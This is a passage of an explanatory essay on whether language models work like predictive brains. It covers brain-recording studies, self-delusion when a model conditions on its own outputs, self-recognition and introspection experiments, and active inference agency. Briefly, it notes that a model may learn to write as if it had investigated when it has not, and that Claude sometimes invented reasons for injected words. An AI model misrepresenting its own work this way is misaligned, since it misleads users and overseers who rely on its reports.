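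They therefore compared layers within a single model. The last layer of GPT-2 is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, that layer should explain variance in the brain recordings that the other layers don't. In the 12-layer version, the ninth layer fitted the recordings best, and adding the last layer explained no significant further variance anywhere in the cortex.

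This result counts against the idea that the brain holds next-word predictions in a form close to GPT-2's output. It is weaker evidence about prediction in general, because a representation can be predictive without coming from the last layer. The tuned lens, for example, can extract much of a model's eventual prediction from its middle layers. The brain may also predict meanings instead of particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but they ask its supporters to say what measurable result would count against it. They regard their findings as a reason not to cite brain scores in favour of predictive coding, not as evidence against it.

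### Activity before a word begins

Brain activity that precedes a word seems to offer more direct evidence. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) studied nine epilepsy patients using electrocorticography, which measures activity with millisecond precision through electrodes implanted in or on the brain. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast without being told to predict anything.

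Fifty other people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Their success on each word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it, and their most common guess matched GPT-2's for 49% of the words. When asked to guess the next word, people can therefore predict much as a language model does.

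To find out whether the patients did so spontaneously, Goldstein and colleagues represented each word with a vector that doesn't depend on context. They could use a word's vector to predict activity recorded at 160 electrodes up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, the fit was also high if they used the vector of that guess instead. After the word began, the activity matched the word the patient actually heard.

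The early signal could arise simply because neighbouring words are related. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so an encoding model given the vector for "Holmes" could learn to predict the activity just before that word, even if that activity was only the response to "Sherlock". To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues removed the previous word's information from each vector. In another test, they used random vectors and dropped repeated word pairs. The early signal remained in both tests.

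Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested these precautions by replacing the brain recording with the sound of the story, which can't predict anything. They measured the sound as loudness in several frequency bands. A word's vector predicted the sound before the word began, and did so better when the word was easy to predict. Both effects also appeared when they replaced the sound with the vectors of the preceding words. Researchers had treated these effects as signs of prediction when they appeared in brain recordings.

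For comparison, they analysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. One set came from three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, and another came from 27 people who each listened to about an hour of computer-generated speech.

| What the coming word's vector predicts | Fit before the word begins | Better fit for predictable words |
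|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Sound, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Brain activity, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sound, computer-generated speech | Yes | No |

In both datasets, the brain results match the pattern of the sound results. The second dataset had far less data per person, which could also explain why it showed no effect of predictability, but Schönmann and colleagues find the difference in the speech a more convincing explanation.

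Even with Goldstein and colleagues' precautions, both effects remain in the sound of natural speech, including that of their own podcast. Removing the information about "my" from the vector for "methods" leaves a vector that still identifies "methods", so the encoding model can relearn what tends to be heard before that word. The finding about wrong guesses is harder to dismiss, but it has a similar weakness. GPT-2's guess is based on the preceding words, so it carries information about words the patient has already heard.

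Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, ran a different test on the same three people's MEG recordings and Goldstein and colleagues' electrode data. If the brain activates a word's representation early, a map fitted to activity after the word begins should also predict activity before it. They fitted the map at about 300 milliseconds after onset, where the fit was best. It predicted earlier activity only in a narrow window just before the word. This overlap could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the early signal. When they removed whatever the early and late activity had in common, the overlap vanished but most of the early signal remained. Most of the early signal is therefore not an early version of the brain's usual response to the word.

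Azizpour and colleagues note that the brain's response to a word keeps changing after it begins, so there is no stable pattern for a prediction to match. A brain could also store a prediction in a different format from the word itself, and this test would miss it. Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that brains predict either. They suggest looking for early brain activity that fits the coming word better than the sound does. They found none with MEG, but electrodes inside the skull produce cleaner data and might detect it.

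### Predicting several words ahead

Caucheteux and colleagues used encoding models to look for a difference between brains and language models. They added information about future words to GPT-2's activations and measured the gain:

F(d) = R(X ⊕ X̃(d)) − R(X)

Here X̃(d) holds the activations for seven consecutive words, the last of them d words ahead, and ⊕ joins the two sets of numbers. The gain in brain scores was greatest at d = 8, about three seconds ahead, where it reached 23%. The best distance was slightly longer in frontal than in temporal regions, and longer for meaning (eight words) than for syntax (five).

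Caucheteux and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts at several timescales and levels of abstraction, whereas language models learn mainly to predict the next word. They also trained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and its own middle-layer representation of the word eight places ahead. This improved its fit to recordings from some frontal and parietal regions by just over 2% on average. The extra objective resembles those of the contrastive and joint-embedding networks, which also predict representations.

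When Azizpour and colleagues tried the first analysis on MEG and electrode recordings, they found no gain before the next word typically began. Adding the next word's vector helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the start of the current word, and the next word typically began after 230 to 240 milliseconds. Adding earlier words did help at the start of the current word, which suggests that the brain keeps past words active for a while.

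The two results may still be compatible. Each fMRI measurement blends the responses to several words, so it may pick up an expectation about the general meaning of a passage that faster recordings miss, a possibility Azizpour and colleagues leave open. A less interesting explanation is that the upcoming words describe the current topic more fully. Caucheteux and colleagues found that random vectors gave no gain, while a continuation written by GPT-2 gave a smaller gain than the real one but a similar pattern. GPT-2's continuation contains no information about the real future beyond what the past supplies, so the gain from it could reflect either the listener's expectations or a better summary of what she has already heard.

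### Surprise after a word

Researchers can avoid the problem of related neighbouring words by studying how the brain reacts once a word arrives. Goldstein and colleagues found that activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began was higher when GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues (2022), in *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension*, used GPT-2 to estimate how predictable each word was in audiobooks that people heard while their brain activity was recorded. They found separate responses to unexpected parts of speech, speech sounds and meanings. Predictions about words also informed predictions about sounds, as expected if higher levels guide lower ones. Heilbron also co-wrote the paper by Schönmann and colleagues, whose objection doesn't apply to this evidence.

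An unexpected word may also be harder to fit into the sentence, and that extra work would increase brain activity even if the brain had predicted nothing. Schönmann and colleagues point out that surprisal, now the usual measure of failed prediction, began as a measure of how hard a word is to fit into a sentence's syntax.

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, argue that a language model's probabilities don't explain how people predict. They accept that the probabilities capture a real pattern, in which people find unlikely words harder to process. But this pattern comes entirely from probabilistic inference in a language model, while it may have other sources in people. They compare the current enthusiasm to a 1960s theory that linked a sentence's difficulty to the grammatical transformations needed to produce it. That theory failed as a whole, though some of its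 results lasted.

Nair and Phillips cite several cases where the probabilities fall short. The probabilities don't distinguish between two reasons why a word may be easy to process, that the context makes it likely or that it is merely associated with nearby words. In "The waiter that the customer served", for instance, "served" is associated with both waiters and customers, but the roles are reversed. Language models don't reproduce people's responses to such reversals well. Their probabilities also don't account for how much difficulty people have with certain syntactic structures.

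Nair and Phillips instead recommend models that specify the steps of comprehension, including some based on predictive coding. In a predictive coding model of reading, an unexpected word leaves larger errors for the levels to resolve. Researchers can compare the model's internal activity with a reader's responses word by word. Nour Eddine and colleagues (2024) built such a model of the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger for unexpected ones. Nair and Phillips say the model explains a range of effects from controlled experiments.

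Ohams and colleagues (2026) extended predictive coding to ordinary reading. Their model reportedly predicts reading data about as well as language models of similar size. This means that two very different mechanisms can fit the same data about equally well, but it doesn't make predictive coding the better explanation.

### Representation, objective or algorithm

Brain recordings give the best support for shared representations. Despite their criticism, Antonello and Huth used encoding models that predicted brain responses to stories not used to fit the models. But the overlap is partial, and a linear map can leave out everything in a language model that has no counterpart in the brain.

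The evidence for a shared objective is weaker. People can predict words and seem to react to surprising ones, but a brain can do both without having learned language mainly by predicting. People may predict because it helps with other goals, such as replying quickly in conversation. To identify the objective from brain scores, researchers would need models that differed only in their objective and had equally general features. Antonello and Huth's correlations show how hard it is to separate a model's objective from the generality of its features.

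Marr's distinction places predictive coding at the level of algorithms, and showing that brains and language models share an algorithm requires evidence about the order and direction of processing. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) comes closer to providing this than a single brain score does. It found that the sequence of layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the timing of responses in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. The paper presents this as evidence of shared computational principles. But any system that starts from individual words and gradually adds context could show a similar sequence, even if it doesn't compute prediction errors.

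*Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales* (Schmitt, Erb and colleagues, 2021) examined how brain regions influence one another. The team trained networks to predict the next word of a story at five timescales, then compared each word's surprisal (how improbable the networks had rated it) with fMRI recordings. Surprisal at longer timescales was reflected in activity further along a pathway from the temporal to the parietal lobe. Surprisal at each timescale also affected the strength of connections to regions associated with neighbouring timescales, both up and down the hierarchy. This is closer to what predictive coding requires, although fMRI is too slow to show prediction errors settling.

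Such a finding would make brains look less like transformers, which have no downward connections within a pass. So stronger evidence for predictive coding in the brain doesn't automatically strengthen the comparison with language models.

Antonello (2026) emphasises in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that encoding models are correlational, and calls for experiments that test causes. One such experiment might disrupt the signals from a higher language region to a lower one just before an expected word. If those signals carry predictions, the lower region's response to that word should then be more like its response to a surprising one.

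## What can a model not learn from text it cannot affect?

A model that only predicts other people's text has no way to learn that its own guesses deserve less trust than their statements. Someone who writes "the museum closes at six" has usually seen the opening hours, so the sentence is evidence of the closing time, but it is not evidence when a model produces it as a guess. Pretraining trains a model to trust the text in its context as much as human writers deserve, and gives it no practice with its own guesses. A model can still learn a good deal about cause and effect from text, because people write down the results of their experiments.

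### Seeing and doing

A barometer's needle drops before a storm. Someone who sees a low needle should therefore expect rain, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference:

P(rain | needle low) > P(rain)

P(rain | do(needle low)) = P(rain)

The first line conditions on an observation. In the second, "do" marks an intervention, which sets the needle regardless of the weather. Low air pressure normally causes both the low needle and the rain, so it is a confounder. Moving the needle with a finger breaks its link to the pressure, so its position no longer tells you anything about the pressure. A model can't learn this from a log of needle positions and rainfall, because the log could look the same if falling needles caused rain.

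### The expert and the two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a sequence model can confuse the two. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of many games, which contain the expert's choices and the results but not what she knew.

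The model predicts the expert's games very well. Before she chooses, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once she opens the left box, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The 1 is the probability that she opens the left box when the prize is on the left, and the 0 is the probability that she opens it when the prize is on the right.

Now the model plays the game itself, without knowing where the prize is. It samples from its prediction of the expert and gets "left". If it conditions on this choice as it would on hers, its belief that the prize is on the left jumps from 0.5 to 1. It would have become just as certain about the right box had it sampled "right". Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In fact, the model was equally likely to choose "left" wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

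P(prize left | do(left)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

An agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. Suppose a model chooses the left box and finds the frog. If it treated its choice as an intervention, it can now infer that the prize is on the right. If it conditioned on its choice, it had already ruled out a prize on the right, and the frog now rules out a prize on the left, so it has no explanation left.

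The same error is less obvious when the expert is fallible. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the expert plays five slot machines and knows which is best. She chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. A model that imitates her without knowing which machine is best starts by assigning each a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

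| Belief that machine 3 is best | After choosing it | After it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice treated as an observation | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Choice treated as an intervention | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The deluded model ends up giving machine 3 higher odds than it did at the start, because its own choice multiplies the odds by six, while the failure divides them only by three. In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, models that conditioned on their choices settled on a wrong machine. One of them played the same inferior machine 19 times and never tried the best one. In three runs with interventions, the models were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

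In a conversation, the hidden variable is whatever people know or intend that the model can't see. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that it's tacos. The chatbot agrees, but the next time the question comes up, it offers cheeseburgers again. People who write such sentences have generally read the menu, so a predictor takes the claim at face value even when the claim is its own. If a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second, then in general

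P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

The right-hand side leaves out what x₂ would have revealed about its writer if a human had written it. A model that is good at inferring hidden causes from context, as in Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, can therefore also infer false ones from its own output.

### A remedy, and some exceptions

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model while it acts, with the expert at hand. In the two-box game, each round would go as follows:

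1. The model predicts which box the expert would open.
2. It samples a choice of its own, say "left".
3. The expert reveals that she would have opened the right box. The model's loss is the surprise of her choice.
4. The game continues from the model's choice. The model predicts what the left box contains, and its loss is the surprise of the frog.

Ortega and colleagues call step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the expert's choice never takes effect, and step 4 factual teaching. Over many rounds, the model finds the prize only half the time, so it learns that its choices carry no information about the prize. They prove that, given enough capacity and training, the model learns to treat its past actions as interventions when it makes predictions.

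Recordings can't replace the expert. Every recording that begins with "left" ends with a prize, because the expert chose left only when the prize was there. More recordings would have the same flaw. Imitators can also fail by drifting into situations the expert never met. Perfect imitation would prevent that, but even a perfect imitator would treat its own choice of left as evidence that the prize is there.

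The problem does not arise if the model can see everything the expert knows. With transparent boxes, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The error is small if the observations soon reveal the hidden variable, as when a customer pastes the whole menu into the chat.

Causal order matters too. In a different game, someone might put the prize in whichever box the player chooses. The choice would then determine where the prize is, and a belief of 1 would be correct. Yet this game could produce the same recordings as the first one, so a model that sees only choices and results can't learn which game it is about to play, whatever its training objective.

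Besides hidden knowledge, a related error called causal confusion can mislead imitators. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a driving model whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking usually continues for a while, the model may learn to brake whenever the light is already on, even though the light is a result of earlier braking and not a reason to brake.

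### Knowing what one has done

When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory system, which can then allow for the sensations the movement will cause. Researchers have proposed that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel with interventions, since both keep a system from mistaking its own actions for events in the environment. The parallel is only partial, because an efference copy helps identify where a sensation came from, while an intervention prevents false conclusions about facts that were settled before the action.

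Active inference agents can manage without an efference copy, an internal copy of their own motor commands. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that know their past moves with agents that have to infer them, for example from finding themselves one square further left. The two kinds performed comparably on navigation tasks in a simple grid world. Some theories of motor control hold that people also lack direct access to their motor commands, so the absence of an efference copy would not disqualify a language model as a predictive processing system.

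A language model's context contains an exact record of every word it has produced, but the record doesn't necessarily mark those words as its own. An action-unaware agent, by contrast, assumes that its past moves were its own but doesn't know which moves it made. Its generative model gives each plan a prior probability that doesn't depend on the hidden starting state, so the agent never assumes that whoever chose the plan knew that state. It avoids self-delusion because its model has the right causal structure.

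### Is a hallucinating model deluded?

Language models hallucinate, presenting false information as fact. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) connects this to a claim from active inference that perception is itself "constrained hallucination", which sensory prediction errors keep in line with reality. Pretraining text provides no such fixed point of reference. The paper compares learning from it to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, speaker and setting. If someone mentions a woman drawing a sword on heretics, she might be in a medieval chronicle, a fantasy story or a video game. Fictional worlds would seem as real as the actual one to a brain that had learned only from such fragments.

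Text generation is more like dreaming than perceiving, because the model has no independent next word to correct it, as it does in training. But a model can generate a false statement without having a false picture of the world. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct date of a battle and 0.3 to a wrong one, its belief is fairly sensible, yet sampling will produce the wrong date three times in ten. Self-delusion begins only if the model then treats the wrong date as established and bases further text on it.

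Kulveit and colleagues add that a deployed model's outputs become part of its input, with nothing to distinguish the two. They liken this to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences, as in the psychiatric symptom called delusion of control. Both treat something they did as if it came from outside, but the patient is wrong about who moved his arm, while the chatbot is wrong about a fact, such as what is on a menu. The comparison also assumes that models can't tell their outputs from their other inputs. The transformer architecture processes both in the same way, but a trained model may have learned the difference.

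Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related weakness. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and had them keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Carrying forward a wrong total can't explain this, because a model was scored as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models showed the effect too, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

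Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training models to predict likely continuations. A page full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums, so a good predictor should produce more of them. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models took them for their own. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a counter accurate over many steps when they only had to add one each time, though they had failed to do so with the running total.

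### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that passive learners can acquire more than correlations. Scientific papers record interventions, which are still interventions when a model only reads about them. A model might also learn from such records a general strategy of first intervening to find out what causes what, and then using the answer.

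To test this, they trained a network purely to imitate recordings of an expert. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects and then chose an intervention to raise a target variable. In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. They then tested the network on systems where D strongly influenced E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones better than they matched simple rules based on correlations. To do this, it had to intervene on the new systems, because observing them was not enough.

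Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on a task described in words. The objects in a scene differed in colour, shape and texture. Picking the object that was unique in one of these respects earned a reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which respect counted. Four worked examples in the prompt covered two of the three respects, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the two familiar respects, so the result shows only what the model could do with a strong prompt.

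Explanations can supply information that the recorded actions lack. In a related task, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so networks couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about one feature, such as shape or texture, later chose objects by that feature.

These results are compatible with the two-box argument, because the expert with the five variables had no secret knowledge. Her experiments followed a routine that didn't depend on the hidden causal links, and her later choices depended on results that the network could also see. The two-box expert, however, knew the answer before she acted. Web text includes writing that shows the evidence behind its conclusions and writing that leaves it out. A programmer's account of tracking down a bug often includes the tests that led to each conclusion,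 while an encyclopedia entry usually gives only the conclusion. A model can learn to investigate by imitating the programmer, but imitating the encyclopedia can teach it to write as if it had investigated when it hasn't.

Chinchilla dates from 2022, which is partly an advantage here because a model's success at causal reasoning after post-training can't show what passive text alone teaches. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and they expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies.

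### Do models recognise their own words?

A model must be able to identify its own words before it can discount them. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote texts and then tried to identify which of the ten had written each one. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 did not exist yet. Other studies have found better self-recognition. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites one in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text on several tasks, while the base version did poorly.

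Models may nevertheless react differently to their own text without being able to say who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is the average surprise a model expects from the next token. Five chat models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference.

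The developers of OLMo 3 released versions from successive stages of training, so G. and Lindsey could see when the effect appeared. It was essentially absent in the base model and appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text formatted as the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse responses then extended it to other text. Neither method requires a model to learn from text it has just generated, so a model can develop this kind of recognition without learning from the results of its own actions.

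Part of the explanation seems to be an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's earlier predictions. G. and Lindsey made Llama's next prediction less certain by shifting its activations towards high surprise, and more certain by shifting them towards low surprise. A transformer's architecture doesn't compare predictions with input, but training can evidently produce something close to that comparison. The signal is a prediction error in a loose sense. It affects the model's confidence, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it passes between levels, as prediction errors do in predictive coding.

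*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found something closer to an efference copy. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". Claude usually said afterwards that the word had been an accident. When the experimenter also added a representation of the random word to Claude's activations before the forced answer, Claude accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the representation after the answer had no similar effect.

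Claude therefore seems to compare what it said with a trace of what it was about to say. The ability is unreliable and depends on the prompt. In related tests, models had to detect concepts that researchers had planted in their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that post-training elicited most of this ability.

A model that recognises its own words might still give them too much weight. The deluded slot-machine player also became more certain after each choice, so low entropy after a model's own text could indicate either self-knowledge or self-delusion. A direct test would be to have the model guess a fact it couldn't know, such as the result of a hidden coin toss, and then check whether it made later predictions as if the guess were true.

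### What acting would change

Suppose the two-box model continues training with the ordinary next-token loss, but on games it plays itself. If it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in its chosen box, its loss is infinite whenever the box contains the frog. If it assigns probability 0.5, its loss is 0.693 nats every time. The same loss that produced the delusion now removes it, because the training data records the model's own choices, which don't depend on where the prize is, instead of another player's.

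Continuing a page of mistakes with more mistakes is a different problem, caused by the training objective itself. A model trained only to predict its own error-filled transcripts would learn to continue them with more errors. It needs an objective that rewards correct answers, such as those used in reinforcement learning. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were trained this way, but they also did more computation before each answer, so either could explain why earlier errors didn't affect them.

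Developers' usual methods provide only part of what the two-box model would need. As G. and Lindsey point out, post-training typically trains the model only on the assistant's outputs. A model that runs a search during training therefore gets no direct penalty for wrongly predicting the results. It learns about the consequences of its actions only to the extent that those consequences affect the score of something it writes.

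## Is a language model a passive predictor or an unusual active inference agent?

During pretraining, a language model is a passive predictor, because nothing it outputs changes the text it learns from. An agent built on the model that runs commands and reads the results has an action-perception loop, which active inference requires. But the loop isn't enough, because an active inference agent picks actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about, whereas a model might pick a command only because people usually type it.

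### The case for passivity

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark and Friston, 2024) accepts that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models. But an organism's model must predict and control the sensory consequences of its actions, so every action tests the model. The paper argues that genuine understanding requires this testing, which the passive models in generative AI lack.

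Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, illustrates the argument with his cat. If he treads on its tail, it wails and scratches, and he learns what his action causes. A language model has only what Clark calls a "verbal fossil trail" of actions, in this case sentences about people who trod on cats and what happened next. He compares the model to someone who has the records of every past experiment but can't run a new one.

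Such a reader could still learn a great deal. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned only by imitating an expert's experiments, yet it later ran useful experiments on new systems. But the reader can't settle a doubt that the records don't cover. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its definition of passive training, which is training on data that someone other than the learner has selected. A child who shakes a box to find out what is inside selects her own data, unlike a model trained on text about her.

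They add that people and AI systems acquire knowledge in opposite orders. People first learn how the world works by interacting with it, and language builds on that. Robot developers often start with a language model and add vision and movement. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, is an extreme example of action coming first. When researchers held a worm still in a tiny chamber and recorded 109 of its neurons, they saw the same patterns of activity that accompany crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Its nervous system seems to model mainly its own movements and little of the outside world. A newly pretrained language model is nearly the reverse, since it contains a great deal of information about the world but has never acted in it.

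*Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on infants to support the importance of acting. At three months, infants can't grasp objects well and don't understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys using Velcro mittens, they recognised the same actions when an experimenter in similar mittens performed them. Acting can teach an infant to understand what she sees. But the claim that acting is essential to understanding is stronger, because it requires that nothing else could have taught her. Di Paolo and colleagues leave open whether future language models could understand. If they did, their understanding would still rest on the experience of the people who wrote their training text.

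### Passivity as a matter of degree

Kulveit and colleagues deny that the difference is fundamental. Their argument uses the Markov blanket, the boundary that active inference draws around an agent. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) describes it as a set of sensory and active states that separate an agent's internal states from the external world. An animal's sensory states include activity in its eyes and skin, and its active states include muscle contractions. The world affects the animal's internal states only through the sensory states, and the internal states affect the world only through the active ones.

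Kulveit and colleagues treat a language model's outputs as its active states and the text it learns from as the source of its sensory states. The outputs change the world when people publish them on websites, carry out plans the model suggested, or pick up its ideas, and when other programs take them as input. Some of these changes eventually show up in training text. To the objection that a language model has no body, they reply that it is still situated, meaning that it interacts physically with some part of the universe, even though nobody can touch it.

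On this account, models already act, but feedback from their actions reaches them slowly. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that a new generation of a model was trained only "once a year or so", and that the effects of the old model's outputs mostly didn't reach the new one's training. The feedback loop becomes tighter if the delay shrinks, if successive models share more of their weights, or if interactions with the model make up more of the training data.

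In an earlier post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit argues that predictive processing makes no basic distinction between training and use, because it assumes that a brain learns continuously, at several speeds. A language model's long gap between training runs could then be an unusual learning schedule rather than a sign that it is a different kind of system. Kulveit also observes that whether the loop is closed depends on the world outside the model, not on its weights.

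This is a good reply to the claim that language models can't act, but a weaker reply to the argument about learning, because a system can have effects without learning from them. A cookbook changes what people cook, and later cookbooks record the new dishes, but the first cookbook stays the same. Similarly, a language model's effects lead to learning only if someone trains a model on the results. If nothing in the new corpus marks the text that the old model influenced, its successor may treat that text as independent evidence, which is a large-scale version of self-delusion.

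### Pseudo-actions and a separate controller

Rao and colleagues grant that developers can treat tokens as actions, but call these tokens "pseudo-actions" because the models have no separate part that chooses what to do. They imagine asking a language model to fetch ripe avocados. It can write "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one and felt it give.

Their alternative is active predictive coding, a theory that extends predictive coding to action. It proposes that each area of the cortex computes two functions:

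sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

aₜ = π(sₜ)

The world model f predicts the next state s from the current state and an action a. The policy π chooses an action suited to the current state and task. The brain can plan by using π to choose an action, using f to predict the resulting state, and repeating from there. When it carries out an action, it uses sensory feedback and an efference copy of the command to update its estimate of the state.

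The functions also form a hierarchy. A higher-level action, such as going to the garage, sets up a lower-level policy for walking there. Control returns to the higher level when the walk is finished, takes too long or produces an error that the lower level can't resolve. In support of the theory, Rao and colleagues cite recordings from mice in which upcoming movements influenced almost the whole cortex, including areas usually labelled sensory. As early as 25 milliseconds before a movement began, researchers could decode it from most of the regions they imaged.

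Separating f from π makes it easier to reuse knowledge. Someone who knows the layout of a building can use that knowledge to find the kitchen or the exit, and only her policy has to change. Rao and colleagues report that the separation helped their networks transfer a world model between tasks. They object that a language model mixes f and π by generating actions with the same network that predicts its inputs.

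However, one network can contain both functions. When an agent issues a command and reads the result, the model's probabilities factorise as

p(command, result | context) = p(command | context) × p(result | context, command)

The first factor can serve as a policy and the second as a world model, as long as the software tracks which tokens are commands. Training poses a more serious problem. Rewarding a command changes weights that are also used to predict its effects, so a better policy could come with a worse world model. Rao and colleagues make the related complaint that reinforcement learning makes a model less faithful to its training data.

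They suggest two ways to give a language model a separate controller. The model could be one prediction network alongside others for vision and touch, with its own policy network choosing the tokens. Or it could stay as it is and handle conversation, while a separate world model and policy deal with the physical world. They cite early evidence that adding a world model makes a language model's physical reasoning more coherent, but the full architecture is still a proposal.

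### Having something at stake

The enactive approach to the mind sets a higher standard for agency. It holds that minds grow out of the way living things keep themselves alive. On this basis, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require an autonomous agent to meet three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system produces and maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
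- *Normativity.* This process determines what is good or bad for the system.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system regulates its own exchanges with the environment according to those norms.

A bacterium meets all three. Its metabolism builds its membrane and other parts, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps the metabolism going, and it swims towards sugar. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call such a system precarious because it falls apart if its processes stop. They think things matter to an organism because it is precarious.

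Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, since a prompt sets off each response. A deployed model's only record is the text that the software feeds back to it, so they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself.

Their statement that a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it is true of a deployed model with fixed weights, but not of a model in reinforcement learning, where its outputs determine how its weights change. Even then, the developers decide what to reward, so the model still fails the normativity condition as Barandiaran and Almendros intend it.

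A system can fail these conditions and still be an active inference agent in the formal sense, because the mathematics requires a prior preference but not a living system. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves describe a simulated bacterium that learned to follow a chemical gradient by minimising expected free energy, although the program had no metabolism to maintain. They also discuss robots that might acquire norms through self-sustaining habits of sensing and moving. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a language model comfortably counts as an agent for anyone who equates the mind with information processing. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "agent" should mean.

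### Four candidate systems

The debate is easier to judge if we specify where the system's boundary lies. The table compares four systems that people may mean by "a language model."

| System | Sensory states | Active states | What changes | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights during pretraining | Text from the corpus | None that affect the corpus | The weights | At every training step |
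| A model within one conversation | The user's messages | The model's replies | The context and the activations computed from it | With every token |
| A tool-using agent | Tool results, error messages and instructions | Commands and messages | The context and any saved files | After every command, often within seconds |
| A lineage of retrained models | Public text and stored conversations in the next training set | Everything the deployed models output | The next model's weights | With each new model |

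Pretraining is passive by either side's definition because the corpus is fixed. But in reinforcement learning, the model's outputs affect its reward, which Kulveit and colleagues count as a minimal loop. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues observe that in robots such an interactive stage is usually much shorter than the pretraining before it.

A conversation forms a loop too. Suppose a chatbot suggests restarting a router, the user replies that it didn't help, and the chatbot then suggests checking the cable. Its first answer changed its later input, and the reply changed its next answer. The chatbot adapts only within the context, so the next user with a broken router will get the same first suggestion.

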